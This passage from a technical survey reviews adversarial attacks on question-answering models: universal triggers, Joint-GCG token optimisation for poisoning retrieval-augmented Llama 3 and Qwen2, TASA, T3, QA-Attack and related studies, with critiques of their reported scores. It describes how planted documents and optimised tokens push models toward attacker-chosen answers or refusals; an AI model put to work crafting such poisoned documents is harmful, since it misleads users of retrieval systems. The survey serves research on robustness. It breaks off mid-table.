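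| Question type | Questions | Target answer | Success with trigger (%) | Success with target alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | to kill american people | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 48.3 | 13.8 |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| Where | 478 | new york | 46.7 | 16.9 |

Across all 2,455 questions, the success rate was about 46%. The surrounding words raised it most for "who" questions, by 34.5 percentage points. For "why" questions, they accounted for nearly all of the success, because the target alone almost never worked. For "when" questions, the date alone produced the target answer more than a quarter of the time, so the surrounding words added only about 15 points.

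These percentages count only the questions for which the model returns the attacker's exact target answer, so comparing them with AddAny's F1 scores does not show that triggers are a weak attack. Suppose BiDAF answers 100 "who" questions with a trigger in place, returning "donald trump" for 48, some other wrong answer for 20, and the correct answer for 32. The attack success rate is 48%, and the model's F1 is 32 if the other wrong answers share no words with the correct ones. The success rate excludes the 20 other errors, including any in which the model returned only "trump" or included an extra word from the trigger.

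The success rate also includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. BiDAF's exact match on "why" questions was only 32.3% before the attack, so a success rate of 31.6% does not mean exact match fell by 31.6 points. Finally, AddAny fits its words to the question it is tested on, whereas a trigger has to work on questions that were not used in the search.

An attacker can change the target answer without running a new search. Replacing "to kill american people" with "bomb in the classroom" in the "why" trigger raised its success rate from 31.6% to 44.5%. With other new targets, the "who" trigger succeeded on 40.8% of questions ("jeff dean"), the "when" trigger on 45.3% ("april 2015"), and the "where" trigger on 49.2% ("los angeles"). These results suggest that the surrounding words work for many answers of the same type, partly because they make the target look like the kind of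 answer the question asks for.

However, a trigger that works on many passages may depend on where it is placed. Wallace and colleagues moved one set of triggers from the front of the passage to the end. Success on "who" questions fell from 34.4% to 13.5%, and on "when" questions from 39.4% to 13.9%. "Where" questions lost less, and success on "why" questions rose slightly. These triggers came from a search that used two copies of BiDAF, so their success rates at the front differ from those in the table. Wang and Bansal moved AddSent's distractors around the passage and found that they are less sensitive to position.

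The order of a trigger's words also matters, much more for some question types than for others. When the researchers shuffled the words before and after the target ten times, average success fell from 31.6% to 1.7% on "why" questions, but only from 34.4% to 27.8% on "who" questions.

### Triggers that look more natural

A simple filter could catch most of these triggers, because ordinary text rarely contains strings like "when may did british". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept Wallace and colleagues' search but restricted it to common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also penalised sequences to which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigns a low probability. They tested their method only on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so its effect on question answering is unknown.

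One of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Triggers of this kind lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. But a person reading a review that began with these words might also call it negative, so many of the altered reviews may not be valid adversarial examples. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own tests on reviews by excluding words that express an opinion. A natural-looking trigger for reading comprehension would have a similar problem, because a sequence that makes more sense is also more likely to state a false answer to the question.

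### Searches against current language models

Published tests of AddAny seem to stop at models of BERT's generation. One obstacle is that AddAny measures progress by expected F1, which requires a list of possible answers with their probabilities. A span model can provide this because its answers are all stretches of the passage, but a language model can generate any text. It is easier to choose one wrong answer and make it more likely, as the trigger search does. Recent attacks mostly take this form, and they use gradients.

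Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied such a search to retrieval-augmented generation in *Joint-GCG*. The attacker adds one document per question to the collection and cannot change the others. The attack succeeds only if the retrieval system includes this document among the five it passes to the language model and the model then gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose.

The added document contains the question, a fluent passage that supports the wrong answer, and a sequence of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) that the program can change. The program uses gradients to shortlist 16 replacements for each position. It then generates 128 altered sequences from these shortlists, tests them, and keeps the best. It repeats these steps 64 times. The basic method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), selects tokens only by their effect on the language model's answer. Joint-GCG also selects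 them by their effect on whether the search system will still return the document.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's output contained the chosen wrong answer. Each dataset contributed 100 questions. The MS MARCO questions come from Bing search logs.

| Dataset | Model | False passage alone | With GCG tokens | With Joint-GCG tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
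| MS MARCO | Qwen2 7B | 49.0 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 72.0 | 92.0 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2 7B | 34.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 59.0 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2 7B | 60.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |

(These results are for a search system called Contriever. Success with the false passage alone was lower with the other system tested, but the optimised tokens again raised it greatly.)

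The false passage alone worked on a third to three fifths of the questions, so only the increase beyond that is due to the tokens. The increase was still large, since the Joint-GCG tokens produced the chosen answer in 83% to 96% of the cases where the false passage alone had failed. Apparently meaningless tokens can therefore strongly affect language models as well as span models.

GCG's results on Natural Questions are weaker because the added tokens made its documents less likely to be retrieved. The search system returned these documents for only 72% of the questions, almost the same as the attack's success rate, so the language model nearly always gave the wrong answer when it received one. Joint-GCG raised the retrieval rate to 99%. Most of this improvement didn't require gradients from the search system. With Llama 3, checking how well each altered document matched the question raised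 the attack's success rate from 72% to 91%, and using the search system's gradients as well raised it to 92%.

These documents are not valid adversarial examples in Jia and Liang's sense, because the false passage contradicts the correct answer. A person who read the same five documents might also believe the false passage. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that repeated the false answer misunderstood the text or understood it and trusted a false source.

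The main results also depend on the attacker knowing which other documents the system will return. Wang and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge, by having GPT-4o-mini write substitute documents for use during the search. For MS MARCO questions, they got these success rates:

| Search system | Model | False passage alone (%) | Tokens fitted to substitute documents (%) | Tokens fitted to real documents (%) |
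|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 62.0 | 94.0 |
| Contriever | Qwen2 7B | 49.0 | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| BGE | Llama 3 8B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| BGE | Qwen2 7B | 27.0 | 36.7 | 92.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the tokens added 43 to 65 points when the program fitted them to the real documents but only 9 to 11 points when it used substitutes. This is evidence against their conclusion that the substitutes substantially reduce the attack's dependence on the real search results. Most of the tokens' effect seems to depend on the exact text around them, even though the model and the question stay the same. A universal trigger, by contrast, comes from a search over many passages, so it can't depend so heavily on any one of them.

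Wang and colleagues also tried a version closer to a universal trigger, in which one document has to affect many questions that contain the same word, such as "xbox". They wanted to stop Llama 3 from answering, and included a written command to do so in the document. Most of the effect came from this command, which alone worked on 76% to 88% of the questions, depending on the word. Adding 32 rounds of search raised the rate to 88% to 96%, a gain of two or three questions out of the 25 tested for each word.

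Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B are small open models from 2024. The attack requires the parameters of both the language model and the search system, so an attacker can't run it directly on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

### Unreadable passages that models can still use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a similar search to look for passages that people would find unreadable but that a language model could still use to answer correctly. These aren't adversarial examples, since the model succeeds where a human reader fails, but they help explain why nonsense can affect a model's answer at all.

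The program starts by shuffling the words of a normal passage *S* and inserting exclamation marks. It then replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose candidates, and looks for the string *x* from which models are most likely to reconstruct the original:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here *M* ranges over two language models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and *t* ranges over instructions, such as "translate the string into ordinary language". In one result, a sentence about Carly collecting starfish became a mix of words from the original, fragments of code, and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

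Duan and colleagues then asked ordinary questions about these passages. One set of passages described invented things, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 fairly easy mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original text, for the shuffled text with which the search began, and for the final result:

| Model | Passages | Original | Shuffled | After the search |
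|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Invented facts | 89 | 55 | 93 |
| Vicuna 7B | Invented facts | 96 | 40 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna 7B | Mathematics | 63 | 12 | 20 |

On the invented facts, the two models did nearly as well with the unreadable text as with the original. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, dropped only from 98% to 88%. However, these questions were scored only on whether the answer contained the right keyword, and a model may pick out a name or number from a jumble without understanding the passage. The mathematics problems are a stricter test because the model has to know how the numbers relate to each other. On these problems, the search roughly doubled the scores for shuffled text, but the two models still did far worse than on the original versions.

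The jumbled passages also keep many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues prevented the search from using those words, the results were much worse.

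## Searching among fluent sentences

AddAny and universal triggers rely on strings no one would write, and AddSent's sentences are readable only because crowdworkers repaired them. Later methods try to search automatically while keeping the text readable, mostly by limiting the search to small substitutions, such as a synonym for a word or one person's name for another's.

### TASA on one passage

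*TASA* (Twin Answer Sentences Attack; Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes two versions of the sentence that contains the answer. One replaces the original sentence and shares fewer words with the question. The other goes at the end of the passage, keeps the words it shares with the question, and gives a false answer.

One of their examples is a passage about Nikola Tesla's youth. While Tesla was ill, his father promised to send him to engineering school if he recovered, and the passage adds in brackets that "his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood". The question is "What did Tesla's father originally want him to do?" The method works as follows:

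1. A program replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, where it can identify them, and finds the sentence that contains the correct answer.
2. It lists the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that this sentence shares with the question, leaving out the answer itself. Here they include "father", "originally" and "wanted".
3. It replaces these words with synonyms from WordNet and PPDB. The bracketed part becomes "his dad had in the beginning required him to enter the priesthood".
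4. It takes a fresh copy of the original sentence, keeps the shared words, and replaces other names and nouns with random ones of the same type. "Tesla's father" becomes "The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs's father".
5. It replaces the answer in the copy, which now states that "his father had originally wanted him to sadden the businessman".
6. It adds the copy to the end of the passage.

BERT answered "sadden the businessman". A person would still answer that Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest, so the example is probably valid. It is hardly fluent, though. The published version also has changes that these steps don't explain. For instance, in a sentence that doesn't contain the answer, Tesla "delivered to" his birthplace instead of returning to it.

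### How the search chooses words

Most words have several synonyms, and there are thousands of names to choose from. The program decides which shared words to replace first by masking each one, which means putting a blank in its place, and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Write *p* for the passage, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer, and *p*₋ᵥ for the passage with word *v* masked. The importance of the word is

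$$I(v) = P(a \mid p, q) - P(a \mid p_{-v}, q)$$

Suppose BERT gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. If masking "father" lowers this to 0.5 and masking "originally" lowers it to 0.8, their importance scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the program replaces "father" first.

It then tries the synonyms and measures how much each resulting sentence lowers the probability. After each replacement, it keeps the five sentences that lower the probability most and continues from those, as in the beam search for universal triggers. It stops when all five lower the probability by at least 0.2, or after five replacements. It builds the distractor in the same way. Every step depends on the model's probabilities, so an attacker who sees only final answers couldn't run the attack, although Cao and colleagues call it black-box.

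The reworded sentences then go through two filters. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0 checks whether the passage still answers the question. The other filter compares the reworded sentence *s* with the original *s*₀:

$$U(s) = \mathrm{sim}(s, s_0) - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s)}{\mathrm{PPL}(s_0)}$$

Here sim is a similarity score of at most 1, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text. The program keeps sentences with a *U* of at least −2. This threshold is lenient, because a sentence with a similarity of 0.9 can have 2.9 times the perplexity of the original and still pass.

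Distractors skip both filters, on the grounds that they cannot affect the correct answer. This is probably why a nonsensical distractor, in which the Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs has a father, could get through.

### TextFooler and T3

Cao and colleagues compared TASA with two earlier attacks. One of them, TextFooler, was built for tasks such as text classification. It replaces words with synonyms until the model makes a mistake, and adds no distractor. To use it on SQuAD, they let it edit any word in the passage except the answer, and ranked the words by how much they affected the probability of the correct answer. In the Tesla passage, TextFooler changed the father's promise into "pledging to transmits him to the advisable engineers schooling", and BERT still answered correctly.

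T3, by contrast, leaves the passage alone and adds a sentence. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *T3*, start by turning the question into a statement with a false answer, much as AddSent does. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." A neural network converts this sentence and its grammatical structure into a list of numbers *z*, and a second network can turn such a list back into a sentence with the same structure. The program can therefore make small adjustments to the numbers, which is impossible with words. It looks for a new list *z′* that minimises

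$$\lVert z' - z \rVert + c \sum_{j} \max\big(\ell_j - t_j,\, -\kappa\big)$$

The first term keeps the new list close to the old one. In the second term, *j* stands for the start and the end of the answer, *t*ⱼ is the model's score for the attacker's chosen position, and *ℓ*ⱼ is its highest score for any other position. This term falls as *t*ⱼ rises relative to *ℓ*ⱼ, until *t*ⱼ is higher by a margin *κ*. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, the search produced "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", which changed the model's answer from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump.

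The original statement would have contradicted the passage, so the attack is valid only if the search changes the statement's meaning. The program accepts a sentence only if it shares no words with the sentence containing the correct answer. This is a weak safeguard, since two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word.

T3 has two versions, one that adjusts the numbers representing the whole sentence and one that adjusts those representing each word separately. The word version lowered BERT's exact match to 29.3%, compared with 49.1% for the sentence version. But people asked to compare the quality of the texts chose the sentence version 69.5% of the time.

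People scored 91.0 on the original passages and 81.8 to 82.9 on altered ones. Wang and colleagues consider this better than AddSent, which lowered human scores by about 13 points. The fairer comparison is with AddOneSent, which lowered them by only 3.4.

### Scores on SQuAD

These are the F1 scores that Cao and colleagues report, with the number of examples for the BERT experiment:

| Attack | BERT | SpanBERT | BiDAF | Examples |
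|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 10,570 |
| TextFooler | 78.2 | 88.1 | 57.0 | 7,919 |
| T3 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 9,622 |
| AddSent | 64.6 | 79.8 | 49.2 | 3,560 |
| TASA | 50.9 | 65.5 | 49.4 | 9,559 |

The averages for the automatic attacks cover only the examples that each attack altered, while adversarial accuracy would also include the unaltered ones. If BERT scored its usual 88.2 on the unaltered examples, its adversarial accuracy would be about 54 under TASA and 81 under TextFooler, so the gap between the two attacks would hardly change.

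The result for T3 is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues, who introduced T3, report that it lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 47.3 when the attacker fixed the false answer in advance, and to 33.2 when the search could also choose the answer's words. Those searches used the model's gradients, while Cao and colleagues ran T3 without them. But even when Wang and colleagues reused sentences built against a different model, BERT's F1 was between 55 and 58, far below the 78.9 in the table. Cao and colleagues ran T3's published code, so it's unclear where the difference comes from.

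TASA's lead over AddSent is also doubtful. Jia and Liang tested AddSent on 1,000 questions, so the 3,560 examples must include several versions of many of them. A plain average over all the versions would overstate the model's F1 under AddSent, which keeps only the version that makes the model answer worst. Some of the 3,560 passages may also be unaltered, which would raise the average further. On Jia and Liang's 1,000 questions, Wang and colleagues found that AddSent lowered BERT's F1 to 52.6, close to TASA's 50.9. For BiDAF, they got 32.0 and Jia and Liang got 34.3, both far below TASA's 49.4. The full AddSent therefore seems likely to be about as strong as TASA on BERT and considerably stronger on BiDAF, though it needs crowdworkers.

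Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complained in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that attacks on language systems were difficult to compare because they had no shared definition of success. The figures for T3 and AddSent suggest that this was still a problem two years later.

TASA's effect also varies widely between datasets. BERT lost about 37 points on SQuAD and HotpotQA, where passages average 137 and 232 tokens, but only 11 to 12 points on NewsQA and TriviaQA, where they average 599 and 784. Cao and colleagues attribute this to length, since changing a few words and adding one sentence affects a long text less. Length can't be the only factor, because BERT lost 24 points on Natural Questions, where passages are about as short as SQuAD's.

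### Which parts of TASA matter

Cao and colleagues also ran TASA on BERT with one part removed or changed at a time:

| Version | F1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 | 9,559 |
| Without the reworded sentence | 70.9 | 8,709 |
| Without the distractor | 67.7 | 5,646 |
| Distractor keeps the correct answer | 68.9 | 9,559 |
| Words replaced in random order | 52.3 | 9,564 |
| Synonyms from WordNet only | 54.1 | 9,262 |
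| Synonyms from PPDB only | 56.4 | 9,482 |
| Without the filter on *U* | 49.2 | 9,654 |

The distractor alone lowered BERT's original score of 88.2 by about 17 points, and the rewording alone lowered it by about 21. The full method lowered it by 37, close to the sum of the two. The comparison is rough because each version altered a different set of examples, and the version without distractors altered far fewer.

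Dividing the full method's examples by which changes they contain gives similar evidence. The method could make both changes in only half of them, usually because the answer sentence in the others shared no suitable words with the question or had no names or nouns to replace. BERT's F1 was 33.0 on the examples with both changes, 63.5 on those with only the rewording, and 70.0 on those with only the distractor.

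Replacing the words in random order, rather than by importance score, raised BERT's F1 by only 1.4 points. The order matters little when the program can change every shared word, which it often can with up to five replacements.

The distractors often led BERT toward the false answer. On passages with distractors, BERT's answers had an average F1 of 39.2 against the false answer, compared with 15.1 for its answers to the same questions on the original passages. (The second figure isn't zero because a false answer can share words with BERT's original answer.) But many of BERT's errors were wrong answers other than the false one.

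### Whether the answer survives TASA's edits

TASA changes the sentence that contains the answer, so it has more ways than AddSent to make the stated answer wrong. The automatic check is not very reliable, because the RoBERTa model that judges whether a question is still answerable gets only 79.9% exact match on SQuAD 2.0. That model also does reading comprehension, so it may share the weaknesses that TASA exploits.

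Cao and colleagues therefore had 63 people judge 150 SQuAD passages, each in three altered versions. For each version, the judges decided whether the stated answer was true, false, or impossible to determine from the passage. They also ranked the three versions by quality, from 1 (best) to 3:

| Attack | Answer still correct (%) | Average quality rank |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.9 ± 4.5 | 1.52 |
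| T3 | 85.9 ± 3.3 | 2.64 |
| TASA | 79.1 ± 4.7 | 1.83 |

If the reference answer is wrong in 20.9% of TASA's examples, part of the drop in BERT's score is not due to reading errors. If BERT would have scored its usual 88.2 on those examples and now scores 0, they account for 0.209 × 88.2, or about 18 of the 37 points lost.

The true share is probably smaller, because the judges saw no unaltered passages, which would have shown how often they reject correct answers anyway. T3 only adds a sentence, often a nonsensical one, to the original passage, yet the judges rejected 14.1% of its answers. Faults in SQuAD itself may explain some of those rejections. In the judges' instructions, the example question is "When did Luther and his wife live?" and the answer given is "The Black Cloister", which is a place.

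If T3's 14.1% is entirely noise of this kind, TASA's rewording made the answer wrong in only about 7% more cases, which could explain about 6 of the 37 points. Invalid examples therefore plausibly account for between a sixth and a half of BERT's loss. The range would be narrower if the same judges had also rated the original passages.

### Changing the question until it has no answer

TASA looks for a wrong answer to the original question. A search can also change what the question asks and look for cases where the model keeps its old answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, did this with BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which can reply that the passage contains no answer. (Undersensitivity is their name for overstability to changes in the input.)

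In one example passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answers "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. If "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in the question, the passage no longer answers it, but BERT still answers "San Mateo", with a probability of 0.99.

Write *y* for the model's original answer and *q′* for the altered question. The attack succeeds if *y* is still the model's answer and

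$$P(y \mid p, q') > P(y \mid p, q)$$

This condition is strict because it excludes questions for which the model's answer stays the same but its confidence falls. However, it doesn't require the original answer to be correct. Welbl and colleagues leave out only the questions that BERT had already classified as unanswerable.

The search replaces names with others of the same type, such as one place with another, and words with others of the same part of speech. The replacements come from large lists collected automatically from Wikipedia. At each step, the search tries a random selection of replacements, keeps the five best questions, and continues from them. It stops as soon as a question meets the condition.

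Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of questions with up to six steps and 256 replacements to try at each step. Swapping words by part of speech succeeded on more than 60% with a single step and 32 replacements, and on up to 95% with a larger search.

Welbl and colleagues then read 100 successful examples of each type:

| Result of the swap | Names (%) | Parts of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: unanswerable, or needs a different answer | 84 | 51 |
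| Ungrammatical | 6 | 10 |
| Grammatical but makes no sense | 5 | 24 |
| Still has the same answer | 5 | 15 |

The question "What were the annual carriage fees for the channels?" was changed to "What were the every year carriage fees for the channels?" The correct answer is still the same, so BERT was right to keep its answer. "Who built the monks?" is grammatical but makes no sense.

Multiplying the success rate by the validity rate gives about 46% for names and 48% for parts of speech, so most of the apparent difference between the two methods comes from invalid questions. Both figures are probably too low, because a question with one invalid substitution often has other successful ones that may be valid. Even without correcting for this, the search seems to find valid failures for nearly half the questions that BERT tried to answer.

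BERT had been less sure of its answers to the questions on which the search succeeded, with an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for those on which it failed. RoBERTa was more resistant than BERT, and the search's success rate against it was 34.5% when swapping names.

Welbl and colleagues reduced the success rate of name-swapping attacks on BERT from 54.7% to 18.9% by adding randomly altered questions to its training, with "no answer" as the correct response. Adding altered questions found by the search instead reduced it only to 28.3%, perhaps because the model overfitted to those questions. Training on random alterations also helped with names that had not appeared in the training substitutions, for which the success rate was 20.7%.

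After training with random alterations, BERT's overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5, but its F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. Some of the improvement against this attack may therefore come from the model refusing to answer more often rather than reading better. Refusals can't explain all of it, because a similarly trained model also improved under AddSent, from 66.0 to 70.3 F1, and all of AddSent's questions have answers.

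### QA-Attack

TASA mainly targets one sentence and works only on models that return spans. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes QA-Attack, which can change words anywhere in the passage and also works on yes-or-no questions. It ranks words by the sum of two scores. The first is how far the attacked model's score for its answer falls when the program removes the word. The second is the word's attention score, which measures how much weight a separate question-answering model gives the word in its calculations.

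The attack normally targets the five highest-ranked words. The program masks each word and uses BERT to predict two replacements. BERT predicts words that suit the surrounding text, so the replacements can mean something quite different from the original word, although Li and colleagues call them synonyms. The program then picks the altered passage that changes the model's answer and has the largest effect on its scores.

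In one of QA-Attack's two sample passages, the question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" and the passage describes the duchy "under Richard I of Normandy". QA-Attack changes the name to "William I of Normandy", and the model answers "William I of Normandy". That answer is reasonable for the altered passage, and a better reading than the original answer, "The French crown", so the example isn't evidence that the model misread anything.

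Li and colleagues report that QA-Attack lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD from 88.5 to 6.4, but there are good reasons to distrust this figure. They give an exact match of 13.3% for the same experiment, yet by the usual definitions exact match can't exceed F1, because every exact match gets full F1. In their comparison, TASA lowers BERT's F1 to 15.3, while Cao and colleagues reported 50.9 for the same attack. In another of their baselines, *Trick Me If You Can*, people write new quiz questions without altering any passage. On yes-or-no questions, three attacks each have the same score on BERT as on LongT5, a quite different model.

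The paper reports no human check of whether the correct answers were still correct. Its similarity and grammar scores can't replace this check, since changing "Richard" to "William" barely affects either score.

### Distractors written by language models

The clumsiest results above come from choosing words one at a time, with little or no check on whether the finished sentence makes sense. A language model can write a whole, fluent distractor, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for Amiraz and colleagues in 2025. They selected "hard" distractors, in effect running a short search among fluent texts, which is closer to AddSent's choice among five sentences than to TASA's word-by-word edits.

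Validity remains the main difficulty. A program that swaps one name for another makes a known change, but a language model can write anything, including a second correct answer to the question. Amiraz and colleagues' automatic filter would have missed such an answer. Having people answer the question from the finished passage would catch these cases. Fluent distractors need this check more than TASA's do, because readers can't rely on odd wording to spot a false sentence.

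## What the failures show about how models read

A low adversarial score shows that a model made mistakes, but not why. Researchers have looked for the causes by sorting the wrong answers, deleting words to see which ones a model relied on, and retraining models on adversarial examples to see what they learned.

### Errors under AddSent

Jia and Liang looked at the questions that their four main models had answered exactly right before AddSent but got wrong after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the new answer came from the added sentence, so the models were not failing just because the passage was longer.

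The single version of BiDAF gave an answer longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in SQuAD's development set, in 5.0% of its failures. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so a distractor can change the predicted end without changing the start, and the model then returns all the text between them. Match-LSTM has a similar structure, but a fixed rule stops it from giving very long answers.

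Jia and Liang also examined which kinds of question models could still answer under attack. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The questions it got right were also more often short, with 32.7% having eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it creates a distractor. A long question still shares many words with its distractor, but a short one may share almost none after AddSent changes an important word.

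A model that picks the sentence that best matches the question's words would likely produce both results. But they are only correlations, and a question that repeats four words of its passage may also be easier for other reasons.

### Which shared words matter

Cao and colleagues tested word matching more directly before they designed TASA. They edited the sentence containing the answer, based on the words it shared with the question, and measured how the F1 of BERT and BiDAF changed. They sorted the shared words into names, other content words (such as nouns and verbs) and function words (such as "the" and "in"), and always kept the answer itself.

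| Edit | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None (F1) | 88.2 | 76.0 |
| Delete every other sentence | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Delete shared names | −4.2 | −6.3 |
| Delete shared function words | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Delete shared content words | −16.7 | −24.5 |
| Keep only shared names and the answer | −15.9 | −18.0 |
| Keep only shared function words and the answer | −22.3 | −22.7 |
| Keep only shared content words and the answer | −1.8 | +4.3 |
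| The same, in the best of several random orders | +2.9 | +10.5 |

For the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", one passage describes an event "at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco". Keeping only the shared content words and the answer leaves "Was located San Francisco." The shortened sentence doesn't mention the Moscone Center, yet BERT's score fell by less than two points on average when Cao and colleagues shortened sentences this way.

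The gains in the last two rows may come partly from the answer being easier to pick out, since every word left in the sentence comes from either the question or the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because sentences with only shared names have the same advantage and the scores on them fell by 16 to 18 points. The last row also includes only the best of the orders tried, so shuffled keywords can be enough for a correct answer, but a typical shuffle may do worse.

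The small effect of deleting names also needs careful interpretation, because some answer sentences share no name with the question and so stay unchanged. Span models must also return an answer, and a person forced to guess from "Was located San Francisco" would probably give the same one. The experiment shows which words guide a model's choice, but not whether the model would choose the same span if it could decline to answer.

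Still, the result helps explain why AddSent works. Three quarters of the distractors in Jia and Liang's sample changed a name. If a model gives little weight to shared names, a sentence about Tadakatsu will look almost as relevant to a question about Tesla as a sentence about Tesla does.

### Why triggers work

A universal trigger has to work on thousands of different questions, so it can't share many words with each one. Wallace and colleagues tested two explanations for its success.

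One is that triggers contain words that usually occur near answers of the right type. For instance, "because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question. Wallace and colleagues took the four words on each side of every answer and calculated how strongly each word *w* was associated with each type of question *t*, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, t) = \log \frac{P(w, t)}{P(w)\,P(t)}$$

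A positive score means that the word occurs near answers to a given type of question more often than chance would predict. "Because" ranked highest among words before the answers to "why" questions. But "how", part of the trigger for "who" questions, never occurs in the four words before the answer to a "who" question.

The researchers then built twenty new triggers for each question type by sampling words with high scores. The best of these did only slightly better than the target answer alone, so word associations explain little of the original triggers' success.

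The same approach worked on natural language inference, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first. For pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding the word "tv" to its start lowered one model's accuracy from 89% to 1.5%. In that dataset, "tv" is associated with contradictions.

The other explanation is that the model picks an answer whose type fits the question word. Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word and added the triggers again. BiDAF then returned the target answer for 100% of the "who?", "when?" and "where?" questions and 96.0% of the "why?" questions.

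When the question was only "who?", BiDAF returned the trigger's answer, "donald trump", over every other name in every passage. That is striking, though not an error in itself, because a bare "who?" has no correct answer. With the full questions, the triggers had succeeded less than half the time, so the rest of the question does affect which answer BiDAF returns.

### Whether rules and search break the same questions

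AddSent and AddAny both exploit word matching, so they might break the same questions. Nizar and Kobren compared them on 1,000 SQuAD questions, with BERT as the victim model. They ran AddSent without its crowdworkers and replaced AddAny with AddAny-kBest, a variant that builds its sequences against an imitation of the victim.

Nizar and Kobren report that BERT failed 606 questions under AddAny-kBest and 538 under AddSent, with 404 in common. BERT had already failed 182 of those 404 before any alteration. They describe a failure as an F1 of 0, but they probably counted answers that were not an exact match. If 606 of 1,000 questions had an F1 of 0, the average could not exceed 39.4, and they give 42.4. Counting exact matches would also fit the 182, since BERT's exact match on unaltered passages was 81.8%, or 182 misses in 1,000.

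On that reading, 818 questions are left that BERT had answered correctly:

| | AddSent broke it | AddSent did not |
|---|---|---|
| AddAny-kBest broke it | 222 | 202 |
| AddAny-kBest did not | 134 | 260 |

If the two attacks were unrelated, they would share about 185 of these failures (424 × 356 / 818). They actually share 222, which is only moderately more. AddSent broke 52% of the questions that AddAny-kBest broke and 34% of the others, so some questions are vulnerable to both attacks, but each attack also breaks many questions that the other does not.

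An evaluator would find 356 failures with AddSent alone and 558 with both, or 68% of the 818. Using both therefore gives a much more realistic picture of how easily BERT fails.

The attacks may still exploit the same weaknesses. When Nizar and Kobren ran the original AddAny directly on BERT, almost every question was vulnerable to some sequence of words, so many of the 134 questions that only AddSent broke would probably also fail under a search that used BERT's own probabilities. AddAny-kBest may have missed them because its imitation of BERT was inexact.

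The damage also varied with the type of answer. Under AddAny-kBest, F1 fell from 96.2 to 51.8 when the answer was the name of a person or thing, but from 89.0 to 19.2 when it was a place. Only about 42 questions were about places, and Nizar and Kobren do not explain the difference.

### What models learn from AddSent's distractors

Retraining can show whether a model can learn the distinction it missed. Word matching rarely gives wrong answers on SQuAD's ordinary training data, so a model might learn to compare meanings once it has seen enough sentences that match the question's wording but don't answer it.

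Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with a distractor for every training example. Having crowdworkers edit so many sentences would have cost too much, so they used the raw output of AddSent's rules. They tested the result on ordinary AddSent and on a version with different fake answers ("Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean") and the distractor at the beginning of the passage. These are the F1 scores:

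| Test | Ordinary training | With AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Other fake answers, at the beginning | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model had almost recovered on AddSent, but it lost nearly all of that gain on the modified version. A model that had learned to compare the distractor's meaning with the question's would have done about equally well on both.

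Wang and Bansal separated the effects of the distractor sentence's position and its fake answer. They trained their extended BiDAF on SQuAD alone, on SQuAD plus AddSent examples, and on SQuAD plus AddSentDiverse examples, which vary both the position and the fake answer. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data in the last two cases.

| Distractor in the test | SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
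|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
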